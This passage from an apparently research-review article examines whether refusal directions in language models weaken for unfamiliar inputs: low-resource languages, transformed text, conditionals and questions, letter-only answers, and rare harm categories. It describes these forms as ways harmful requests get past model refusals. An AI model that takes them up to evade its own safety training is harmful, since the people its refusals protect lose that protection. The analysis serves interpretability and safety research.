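| Ivanova, Qwen2.5-14B | English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| | Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| | Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| | Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
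| | Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Llama complies with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, even though its harmful and harmless prompts are further apart in Yoruba. Separation therefore doesn't explain why Yoruba is so vulnerable in Llama. Yoruba also has a higher silhouette score than German in Qwen2.5-7B. One possible explanation is that the Yoruba prompts are all shifted together, which would not change the silhouette score because it depends only on the distances between prompts. The harmful and harmless prompts could also be far apart in directions that have little to do with refusal.

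The results from Qwen2.5-14B fit the separation account much better. Silhouette scores fall as compliance rises, apart from a small reversal between Bashkir and Tajik. The English refusal direction still has some effect in these languages. Adding it lowered compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but left it at 41% in Bashkir (down from 88%) and 43% in Tajik (down from 92%).

Ivanova also found a problem with reading every language at the same layer. At layer 30, where the English direction came from, the direction computed from Bashkir prompts was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of about −0.01. The best match came around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and around layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. A low projection at the usual layer could therefore mean that the signal appears elsewhere in the network. This evidence comes from one model, and the check on the Bashkir translations relied on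 knowledge of Russian and Turkish, not Bashkir.

### Do harmful prompts lose more than harmless ones?

To test the familiarity hypothesis, researchers need to remove the part of the shift that harmless prompts share. They can do this by comparing the gap between the harmful and harmless averages in each language with the gap in English:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\hat{r} \cdot (\mu_\ell - \nu_\ell)}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

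Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\nu_\ell$ are the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts in language $\ell$, and $r$ is the English refusal direction. The length of $r$ is the English gap, so $R_\ell$ is the share of that gap remaining in language $\ell$. In the example with shifted scores, the gap narrows from 3.5 to 2.5, so 71% remains.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports this share for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three models. It was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model. In some of those it was negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where 27% of the gap remained. The raw projections for those prompts were negative, so someone looking only at raw scores would have missed it.

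These results are hard to reconcile with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found AUCs well above chance in every language, including Amharic and Swahili. The two studies used different prompts and layers, and Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct their translations and derived the refusal direction from English alone. Nobody has tested which difference matters. Native speakers judged that the models understood these languages poorly, and some Amharic replies contained corrupted text, so poor comprehension may explain part of the lost gap.

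Closely matched prompts give a better comparison. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, paired each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless version that kept the sentence structure but replaced the harmful phrases. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence became one for a letter encouraging peace. They translated the pairs into 17 languages and measured the gap between the harmful and harmless versions along a single direction. To get this direction, they started with the English refusal direction and adjusted it to widen the gap in English and other languages.

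In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap in projection between paired harmful and harmless prompts fell from 9.7 in English to an average of 5.3 in the other languages. It fell from 6.1 to 3.8 in Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, and from 2.8 to 0.75 in Llama-3.1-8B. Since the paired prompts share a language and most of their wording, any shift that the language causes in both should largely cancel out. Harmful prompts therefore seem to lose more of their projection than harmless ones, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

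In the lowest-resource languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu, the gap was close to zero in all three models. Even classifiers trained separately on Yoruba and Zulu prompts could barely distinguish the harmful ones in late layers, which suggests that the models failed to represent the harm at all. In most higher-resource languages, similar classifiers had AUCs of at least 0.85, so lower projections in those languages are more likely to reflect a refusal response that failed to generalize.

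The choice of harmless prompts also affects how intact the ranking looks. Aziz and colleagues took theirs from Alpaca, whose everyday instructions differ from harmful requests in subject and wording. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the comparison with XSTest, where the harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. They trained classifiers on English activations and applied them to nine other languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, the results for four of those languages were:

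| Language | AUC with ordinary harmless prompts | AUC with look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Classifier performance in Amharic fell almost to chance when topic and wording no longer distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. A high AUC against ordinary harmless prompts may therefore show only that the model can recognise an alarming subject. The classifiers use many dimensions of the activations, so the test doesn't directly measure the refusal projection, but Aziz and colleagues' figures could be too optimistic for the same reason.

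Translation quality explains only part of this pattern. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts kept their meaning about equally well when translated back into English, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Another possible cause is that models split words in some languages into many more tokens. Qwen used about eight tokens in Telugu for every English word. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of this splitting from that of scarce training data.

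### Rare in safety training, or just rare?

Because the amount of safety data the models saw in each language is unknown, these studies use the amount of web text or other language resources as an imperfect stand-in. Japanese is a high-resource language by Aziz and colleagues' measure, but Llama refused only 57% of harmful prompts in Japanese, compared with 75% in Greek and 77% in Hebrew, both medium-resource languages. Gemma refused 86% in Swahili, a low-resource language. Differences in safety training could explain these exceptions, but so could other features of the languages or translations.

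Experiments that control the safety data have had mixed results. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with two Llama models whose refusal directions had been removed. They retrained copies to refuse, using either 2,889 English examples or the same number in each of 12 European languages. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers in six of the less well-resourced languages, including Slovenian and Latvian.

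| Model | Before retraining | English examples only | Examples in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 70B | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% |

In the smaller model, English examples alone restored refusal at least as well as examples in all 12 languages. In the larger model, the multilingual examples helped a great deal, but that training set was also 12 times as large. Both models had gone through ordinary safety training before their refusal was removed, so they may have kept traces of that training in several languages.

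Refusal training can also carry over to languages it didn't include. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained several open models on safety data in 44 languages and tested them in 60. The languages missing from the training improved almost as much as those it included. This transfer has limits. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, when trained only on high-resource languages, still answered 23% of the harmful prompts in MultiJail, a multilingual test set, and that adding data from other languages worked better. Still, a prompt isn't necessarily unfamiliar because the safety data lacks its language. Its familiarity may depend on whether the model represents the translated request much as it represents requests it has learned to refuse.

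The gap between languages also varies among newer models. On one set of harmful requests, Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of the requests in English and 0.4% in translation. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers in English but gave them to 13.7% of the translated requests. Having less training text in a language therefore does not inevitably make a model refuse less in that language.

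The language studies support the idea that refusal projections fall as prompts become less familiar to the model. They are much weaker evidence that a low projection means a prompt is far from the safety training data, because poor comprehension, a general language shift and a signal at another layer can all produce the same score. A stronger test would take copies of one pretrained model and give each the same amount of safety training in a different set of languages. If the gap between matched harmful and harmless prompts grew most in the languages used for each copy's safety training, pretraining could not be the reason, because all the copies would share it.

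## How much do wording and format move the projection?

Changing only the form of a harmful prompt can lower its cosine with the refusal direction by about two-thirds. For certain open-ended questions about hazardous topics that Llama-3.1-8B usually refuses, the average cosine falls from about 0.11 to 0.035 when the prompt demands a one-letter answer. This drop doesn't show that the format is rare in the safety training data, because the demand also changes the kind of reply requested. The best evidence that rare forms weaken refusal comes from experiments that changed the training data, but those measured the models' answers, not their refusal projections.

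### Text in a form missing from the safety data

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, rewrote prompts using simple, reversible rules that keep the content but make the text look unlike ordinary language. Llama-3 8B could not use this text at first, so they fine-tuned the model to read and write it. They therefore knew what the model had learned about this kind of text, which is not the case in most studies of translation or obfuscation.

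Llama-3 8B's skills carried over to transformed text much better than its refusals did. After learning the transformation from harmless examples alone, the model solved school maths problems almost as well in transformed text (64%) as in plain text (67%), but it gave harmful answers to 40% of transformed harmful requests, compared with 2% of plain ones.

Li and colleagues then added examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data. Plain-text examples barely reduced harmful answers to transformed requests, from 40.3% to 38.3%. The same examples in transformed text reduced them to 8.3%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Only the form of the examples differed, so the improvement came from covering that form in the safety data. This is strong evidence that refusal can depend on how familiar the model is with a form, at least when it has only just learned that form.

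The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that score a weighted sum of the model's activations, to separate plain harmful requests from matched harmless ones. In layers 16 to 20, the probes' AUC was about 0.99 on plain text but only about 0.80 on transformed text. In the first eight layers, it was at chance on transformed text, probably because the model was still decoding the prompt. Switching off the fine-tuned changes in those layers cut the model's decoding success from 85% to 2%.

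The researchers also replaced some of the activations for each transformed harmful request with those from its plain version. This cut harmful answers from 52% to 2% in a model trained only on harmless transformed text, and from 68% to 8% in one also trained on harmful transformed examples. The plain activations therefore contained something the model needed in order to refuse. That could be a stronger representation of harm, a stronger refusal signal or both, because the replacement carried information about the whole plain prompt.

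The lower AUC suggests that the new form partly hid the harm, so misrecognition may explain some of the failures. In a related test, Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 49% of transformed requests when it answered them directly, but to 21% when it first wrote them out in plain text. None of these experiments measured the refusal projection, because the probes were built to detect harm.

### Commands, questions and conditionals

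Ordinary changes of grammar can also weaken refusal. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 100 harmful commands from JailbreakBench in seven other forms, including questions, indirect statements and conditionals. They gave each model ten attempts at every prompt and measured the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful answer. In all 16 models, this share was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for conditionals than for commands.

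The models' representation of harm seemed to change much less. A classifier trained only on the activations for commands could tell harmful requests from harmless look-alikes with about 70% accuracy in every form. That accuracy is modest, but its stability suggests that the new forms did not simply hide the harm.

To test whether the training data was responsible, Klerings and colleagues trained three versions of the Llama-3.1-8B base model: one without safety examples, one with safety examples written as commands, and one with safety examples in mixed forms. The table shows the percentage of harmful test prompts that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts.

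| Form of the test prompt | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Indirect statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Training on safety examples written as commands barely improved the model's refusal of harmful requests written as conditionals, while training on a mix of forms improved it a lot. The mix also contained fewer commands, and the model became worse at refusing requests in that form. Both results fit the idea that refusal is strongest for the forms that safety training covers. The requests meant the same thing in every form, so a change in the kind of answer they called for probably doesn't explain the results.

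Indirect statements are an exception, because the model learned to refuse them almost as well from commands alone as from mixed examples. A form can therefore be missing from the safety data and still trigger refusal. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the harmful aim may be more explicit in both commands and indirect statements.

It is less clear that unfamiliar forms explain the failures of released models. Klerings and colleagues checked whether the last sentence of each prompt in the post-training data for Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3 was a command or a question. Commands made up 59% to 87%, depending on the model and training stage. But these figures cover all post-training data, and the safety prompts for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 had a more even mix. Both models were still sensitive to grammar, which the researchers attribute to the imbalance in the rest of the data. They did not count conditionals,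 the form that caused the most failures.

Another experiment connected grammar to the refusal projection. Klerings and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into features people can often interpret. They searched the early layers of Gemma-2 2B for features that would raise the refusal projection and that responded differently to commands and conditionals. One had an automatically generated label describing imperative verbs. Amplifying it made the model refuse every harmful non-command it had previously answered, while amplifying random features did so only 18% of the time. Suppressing it produced harmful answers to just 8% of harmful commands.

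The feature's effect on the projection is partly a result of the search, because the researchers looked for features that raise the projection and then amplified them enough for prompts to cross the average score of refused requests. The experiment shows that a signal related to commands can contribute to refusal, but not how far an ordinary rewording lowers the projection. Three larger models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands, so command form alone isn't enough to cause refusal.

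### Questions that demand a single letter

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, measured how a change of format affects similarity to the refusal direction. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To make open-ended versions, they removed the answer options and reworded the questions that depended on them. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each open-ended question ten times and counted a question as usually refused if the model declined at least six times. The model almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form.

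They computed the refusal direction from refused and answered prompts in BeaverTails, a separate collection. At layer 11, the average cosines were:

| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |
| Usually refused questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple-choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | about 0.03 |

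Putting the hazardous questions in multiple-choice form removed roughly 90% of the gap between them and the harmless reference prompts. Among the open-ended questions, the ones the model refused more often also had higher cosines. This pattern disappeared in multiple-choice form, where all the groups had cosines close to those of the harmless prompts.

The result was much weaker in Qwen3-8B. The open-ended questions still tended to score higher, but the cosines in both formats were close to zero. Qwen also refused few of the questions. One comparison group had 40 questions and the other 27, so Epifantsev and colleagues treat the Qwen results as only suggestive.

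They then tested which part of the multiple-choice format mattered in Llama, using the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as most of its refusals do. For questions it usually refuses, this probability was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options but didn't tell the model to reply with a letter. It stayed between 0.34 and 0.52 when they added a sentence introducing the question as multiple-choice. Telling the model to answer with only a letter reduced it to about 0.05. Three wordings of this instruction had similar effects, whether they appeared in the user's message or the system prompt.

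The result suggests that refusal weakens because the prompt calls for a different kind of answer, rather than because its format is unfamiliar. The list of options changes the look of the prompt at least as much as the instruction does, but only the instruction lowered refusal. The two explanations are still hard to separate completely, because safety training may contain few harmful questions that demand a single letter, and Epifantsev and colleagues did not check the training data.

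Another experiment tested whether choosing a letter competes with refusing. In Llama, switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of starting with "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads had little effect. This is some evidence of competition, but refusal in Llama remained far less likely than without the letter instruction, and in Qwen it did not return at all.

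### Statements turned into questions

A model may have good reason to treat a harmful claim differently when it is phrased as a question, because asking about a claim doesn't endorse it. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) therefore tested the same claim as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by "Yes". Adding "Yes" restores the endorsement but keeps the question form.

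Across 108 sets of prompts, Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions, and 19.4% of the questions followed by "Yes". If refusal depended only on what the whole message endorsed, the model should have refused the questions followed by "Yes" about as often as the statements.

The pattern was similar in 105 additional samples. Turning the statement into a question lowered the refusal projection in 99 of them, and adding "Yes" recovered 63% of the drop. Much of the drop therefore seems to reflect the missing endorsement. The remaining 37% could come from unfamiliarity, since safety data may contain few users who answer their own harmful questions. It could also come from the model responding to the question without fully accounting for the "Yes". Xu and colleagues did not examine the training data, so we can't tell which.

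To find out why refusal did not fully return, they selected 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. At layer 52, they subtracted the activations for the question followed by "Yes" from those for the statement, over the last 21 token positions. Adding this difference to the activations for the question followed by "Yes" made the model refuse in 12 of the 13 cases.

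That result is less surprising than it sounds. Let $z(P)$ be the activations for the statement and $z(QA)$ those for the question followed by "Yes". The intervention gives:

$$z(QA) + \left(z(P) - z(QA)\right) = z(P)$$

So at those positions, the model continued from the same layer-52 activations it would have had if it had read the statement. A more informative test added only the part of the difference that lay along the direction between the statement and the plain question. This restored refusal in 11 cases, while adding the perpendicular remainder restored it in none. When the researchers also removed the refusal direction from the first part at the last two positions, it restored refusal in only 1 case. The question form therefore seems to have prevented refusal in these cases largely by lowering the refusal projection.

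The 13 cases are a small sample, chosen because they showed the mismatch. But Xu and colleagues also averaged the differences from these cases and added the result to 15 new examples that the model had answered. The model then refused 11 of them, but it also began to refuse 2 of 26 harmless prompts.

### When the direction itself encodes form

A prompt's form can also lower the projection because of how researchers compute the direction. Xu and colleagues built theirs from 64 scenes, each written as both a statement and a question, and sorted the prompts by whether the model refused them. Since the model refuses statements more often, the refused group probably contained a larger share of statements than the answered group.

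The refusal rates from the 108 prompt sets show how large this imbalance could be. At those rates, the model would refuse 32 statements and 9 questions and answer 76 statements and 99 questions. Statements would then make up 78% of the refused group and 43% of the answered group. If $v$ is the part of the difference specific to refusal and $w$ is the vector that statement form adds to an activation, the difference in means would be:

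$$v + (0.78 - 0.43)\,w = v + 0.35\,w$$

A question could therefore get a lower score just because it lacks $w$. Harmfulness directions have the same problem when harmful and harmless prompts end in different tokens. Some of the drop that Xu and colleagues measured could come from how their direction was constructed, although their interventions show that the direction also affects refusal.

The usual contrast sets have a similar weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on several models' activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread.

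For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca was 99.5% accurate on ordinary test prompts, but it classified only 20.6% of the AdvBench prompts that had been altered to be harmless as harmless. The figure rose to 96% when GPT-4o reworded them, because the classifier had learned to treat AdvBench's phrasing as a sign of harm. Wang and colleagues also found that simple classifiers based on words and short phrases, with no access to activations, were 84% to 100% accurate on the standard datasets.

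Other probes depend only partly on wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that its probes clearly beat word-based methods on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. But on a separate set of prompts, much of this advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

These studies used trained classifiers, so their error rates don't apply directly to a difference in means. But Arditi and colleagues also included prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca in their contrast set, so their refusal direction may partly encode phrasing too.

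### Does the direction measure how typical a request is?

In a 2026 forum post, the author used an informal experiment to argue that a direction separating refusal from compliance mostly measures how much a text resembles a typical instruction. The experiment used 20 groups of four short texts. The texts in each group covered every combination of grammatical register (command or factual statement) and content (harmful or neutral). For example, one group had commands to write tutorials on making a bomb and making a candle, along with factual statements about bombs and candles.

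The author projected all 80 texts onto the direction in nine models, from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and calculated partial eta squared for each factor:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $SS_{\text{factor}}$ is the variation in scores associated with the factor, and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that neither factor nor their interaction explains. The average was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content, and register had the larger effect in all nine models.

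However, the author derived this direction from 15 pairs of short phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", so it differs from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues derive from harmful and harmless prompts. The author averaged each phrase's activations over every token at the middle layer, took the difference within each pair, and found the first principal component of those differences, the axis along which they vary most.

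Principal component analysis could discard what the pairs have in common, because it normally subtracts the average difference before finding the axis of greatest variation. A difference in means is that average. For example, if the differences for two pairs are (3, 2) and (3, −2), their mean is (3, 0), which points along the first axis, but they vary only along the second. If the experiment used the standard procedure, its direction could be at right angles to the average difference between refusal and compliance phrases. The same problem might explain why a second direction, computed from pairs of harmful and neutral commands, barely responded to content (partial eta squared of 0.006).

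The sign of the direction is also unclear, because a principal component can point either way along its axis. The author associated high scores with compliance when explaining why ordinary instructions scored high, but with refusal when explaining why rewording a command as a statement might get past a model's safeguards. In Llama-3.1-8B, the command about candles scored 0.957 and the one about bombs 0.944, which is the expected order only if high scores mean compliance. Reversing the direction would leave partial eta squared, and so the size of the register effect, unchanged, but it would change whether a higher score means more refusal or less.

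The registers compared in the forum experiment also differed in purpose as well as grammar. A command asks the model to do something, while a factual statement about bombs contains no request to refuse. In the experiment by Klerings and colleagues, indirect statements still conveyed a request, and Gemma-2 2B refused 98% of the harmful ones. The difference in projection in the forum experiment may therefore come from whether the text asks for anything. That difference also appeared in base models, so if the direction does measure typicality, it probably measures how typical a prompt is of pretraining text rather than of safety data.

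To test whether the result applies to the refusal direction, researchers would need to compute a difference in means at the template tokens, using harmful and harmless prompts with the same mix of forms so that the vector $w$ cancels. They could base these prompts on the contrast set in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which has 213 matched groups of four prompts. Its harmless controls keep the topic and structure of the prompts that call for refusal. If the new direction controls refusal, researchers could then use it to score harmful and harmless requests in several forms, all calling for the same kind of answer.

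Researchers would also need to vary the safety data to tell whether rarity was responsible. They could extend Klerings and colleagues' training experiment by measuring projections in each version of the model. If safety examples written as conditionals widened the gap in projection between harmful and harmless conditionals more than the same examples written as commands did, that would be direct evidence that the projection depends on how familiar a form is.

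## Does the projection fall for kinds of harm that are rare in safety training?

No published study appears to have left a kind of harm out of safety training and then measured the refusal projection of prompts about it. Models give harmful answers more often when a prompt involves a kind of harm that is rare in their safety data. But a lower projection for these prompts would be hard to interpret, because they can project weakly onto a direction computed from common harms even when the model firmly refuses them.

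### Rare categories draw more harmful answers

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained Llama, Qwen and Yi models of 8 or 9 billion parameters to refuse. They started from versions that other developers had altered to stop refusing. They used direct preference optimization, which takes a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt and makes the safe one more probable relative to the unsafe one. The cleaned dataset has 10,931 pairs of answers.

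The test prompts came from AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, which are collections of harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training and test prompts into 11 categories of harm and an "other" group. Some categories were rare in training, each making up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together, these rare categories made up 14.0% of the training prompts but 38.6% of the test prompts. After standard preference training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the test prompts in the rare categories and 16.5% of the rest.

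| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers, standard training | Harmful answers, curriculum training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
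| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Child sexual abuse is the clearest exception, because it is the rarest category and the only one with no harmful answers. The rank correlation between a category's share of the training data and its rate of harmful answers is −0.34 across the 11 categories of harm, but −0.78 without child sexual abuse. The "other" group is the opposite case, because it counts as a common category but has a high rate. Without it, the common categories would average about 13.8%.

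Severity could explain part of the pattern. Political campaigning and unqualified advice have the highest rates among the 11 categories, and many requests in these two categories are mild enough that a model might answer them even if training covered them well. Kumar and colleagues do not report results by category from before the training, so we can't tell how much of the difference already existed.

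The last column of the table shows the results of curriculum training, which uses the same data but starts with the prompts that the model already answers most safely. Harmful answers fell to 7.5% in the rare categories and 4.4% in the rest. The rare categories did better under the curriculum than the common ones did under standard training, with no change in coverage. But they still drew harmful answers 1.7 times as often as the common categories, compared with 1.8 times under standard training.

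Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the training and test prompts came from different distributions. They converted each prompt to a vector with a separate text-embedding model and trained a simple classifier to tell which set the prompt belonged to. If the two sets were alike, the classifier could only guess, and its AUC would be near 0.5. The AUC was 0.503 for two halves of the training data, compared with 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.998 for AdvBench.

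This confirms a distribution shift, but the shift could be in wording as well as in kinds of harm. A high AUC also doesn't mean the prompts are far apart, since a small but consistent difference is enough to separate them. AdvBench was the easiest collection to tell apart from the training data, yet of the three it drew the fewest harmful answers from Llama and Yi and the most from Qwen.

The study varies exposure, which a test of the familiarity hypothesis requires, but it does not report refusal projections. Scoring the prompts on each model's original refusal direction would not be enough to add them. The usual way to stop a model refusing is to edit its weights so that it can no longer write to that direction, and retraining may therefore have built refusal along a different one.

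### Different categories, different directions

Scoring every category on one direction assumes that the model refuses them all in the same way, which Joad and colleagues found to be only partly true. Six of their 11 kinds of refusal concern safety or content policy, and the cosines between the directions for those six ranged from 0.51 to 0.92 in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Sampling error can't explain the lower values, because directions computed from repeated samples of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts for the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with one another. Zhao and colleagues also found differences between categories, but harmfulness directions differed more than refusal directions.

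Some of the variation may come from the collections of prompts rather than the kinds of harm. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes, both from SORRY-Bench, had a cosine of 0.92. The direction for general harmful requests from WildGuardMix had cosines of only 0.51 to 0.73 with the four SORRY-Bench directions. The harmless prompts for all five directions came from WildGuardMix, so the SORRY-Bench directions may all partly reflect differences in wording between the two collections.

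The 11 directions steered Gemma most similarly at high strength, when it refused nearly everything. At a lower strength, the six safety directions made it refuse 56% to 82% of harmless prompts, compared with 38% to 40% for the four directions based on vague or impossible requests.

By contrast, removing the directions often had little effect. In Gemma, removing the direction for help with crimes stopped 14% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, and removing any one of the other ten stopped 4% or less. Most of these category directions would probably fail the removal test that Arditi and colleagues used to choose theirs.

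Joad and colleagues conclude that a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal generalizes much better, but their detailed results are less clear. Simple mixtures stopped an average of 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. The much higher figures in the paper's summary (81%, 70% and 87%) came from a mixture limited to short questions that the model plainly refused, for Gemma and Llama, and from WildGuardMix prompts alone, for Qwen. Choosing prompts that the model clearly refuses may therefore matter more than covering more categories.

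Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found an even wider angle in the same Gemma model when they compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. A direction separating these questions from ordinary ones had a cosine of only 0.24 with the usual harmful-minus-harmless direction. The model still declined every question about itself in their test, although about a third of its replies were deflections rather than outright refusals. The evidence is limited because each direction was computed from only 10 prompts per category, but it suggests that a model can reliably decline a kind of request that projects only weakly onto a direction computed from harmful prompts.

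Adding the harmful-minus-harmless direction to the activations for questions about the model changed the wording of its refusals. The frequency of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, but was 2.2 or below with random directions of the same size. The refusal projection may therefore reflect the kind of refusal the model is about to give as well as how likely it is to refuse.

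### A cone of refusal directions

Even within ordinary harmful requests, refusal doesn't depend on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging activations. They adjusted a random vector until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it made the model answer harmful ones while barely changing its answers to harmless ones.

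They then extended the search to whole sets of directions. Given $N$ vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of unit length at right angles to one another, a cone contains every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except zero. The search adjusted the $b_i$ until directions sampled from anywhere in the cone controlled refusal. It found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

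A prompt can score very differently on directions from the same cone, even though those directions might control refusal equally well. For example, a prompt that scores 3 on $b_1$ and 0 on $b_2$ scores about 2.1 on the direction halfway between them.

If one kind of harm mainly activated $b_1$ and another $b_2$, a single direction would underestimate at least one of them. Wollschläger and colleagues did not test this, and their results don't connect the dimensions of a cone to kinds of harm. They did find several directions that seem to work separately, in that removing one barely changes how strongly the others appear in the activations. But they optimized all of them towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have missed other mechanisms.

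### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Comparisons between categories are more reliable when the prompts match. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026) uses matched prompts to compare refusals made because the model doesn't know the answer with refusals made because answering would be unsafe. A question about a fictional person's phone number calls for the first kind of refusal, and the same question about a real private individual calls for the second. Each question has an answerable version with the same topic and structure. Subtracting the activations for the answerable versions from those for the original questions gives one direction for each kind of refusal.

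The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models at the layer where they were most alike. In Gemma it was 0.71, whereas Joad and colleagues found 0.13 to 0.31 between their WildGuardMix safety direction and the directions for vague or impossible requests. The studies used different layers and kinds of refusal, but the gap suggests that unmatched prompts can make refusal directions look more different than they are.

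However, classifiers transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the reverse. One trained to recognise prompts that call for a safety refusal was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, while one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. How well scores carry over from one category to another can therefore depend on which category supplied the training prompts.

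The difference between the two kinds of refusal also grew sharply in the last few layers, while the shared part was strongest between a quarter and halfway through the network. A projection from those earlier layers should depend less on the reason for refusing. These results come only from prompts that all six models refused as intended, so they don't show what happens to a category that a model has barely learned to refuse.

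### Unfamiliar to the contrast set

A low score for a new category may therefore mean only that the contrast set left that category out. The size of this effect follows from the angle between directions. Let $\nu$ be the average activation for harmless prompts, $\mu_c$ the average for the new category and $r_c = \mu_c - \nu$ the direction computed from that category. On a unit direction $\hat{r}_h$ computed from other harms, the gap between the new category and the harmless prompts is

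$$\hat{r}_h \cdot (\mu_c - \nu) = \lVert r_c \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. On its own direction, the gap would be the full length $\lVert r_c \rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the gap that survives when researchers borrow a direction from another category. By this measure, requests for unqualified professional advice in Joad and colleagues' data would keep only 51% of their gap on the WildGuardMix direction, while requests for help with crimes would keep 92% on the hate speech direction. Neither figure depends on how often these harms appeared in Gemma's safety training.

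The control for this problem is to recompute the direction with the new category included and check whether the low score remains. Suppose harmless prompts average (0, 0), common harms average (4, 0), and a rare category has one of two possible averages. The recomputed direction uses equal numbers of common and rare prompts.

| Average for the rare category | Original direction, common and rare | Recomputed direction, common and rare |
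|---|---|---|
| (2.4, 3.2) | 4.0 and 2.4 | 3.6 and 3.6 |
| (2.4, 0) | 4.0 and 2.4 | 4.0 and 2.4 |

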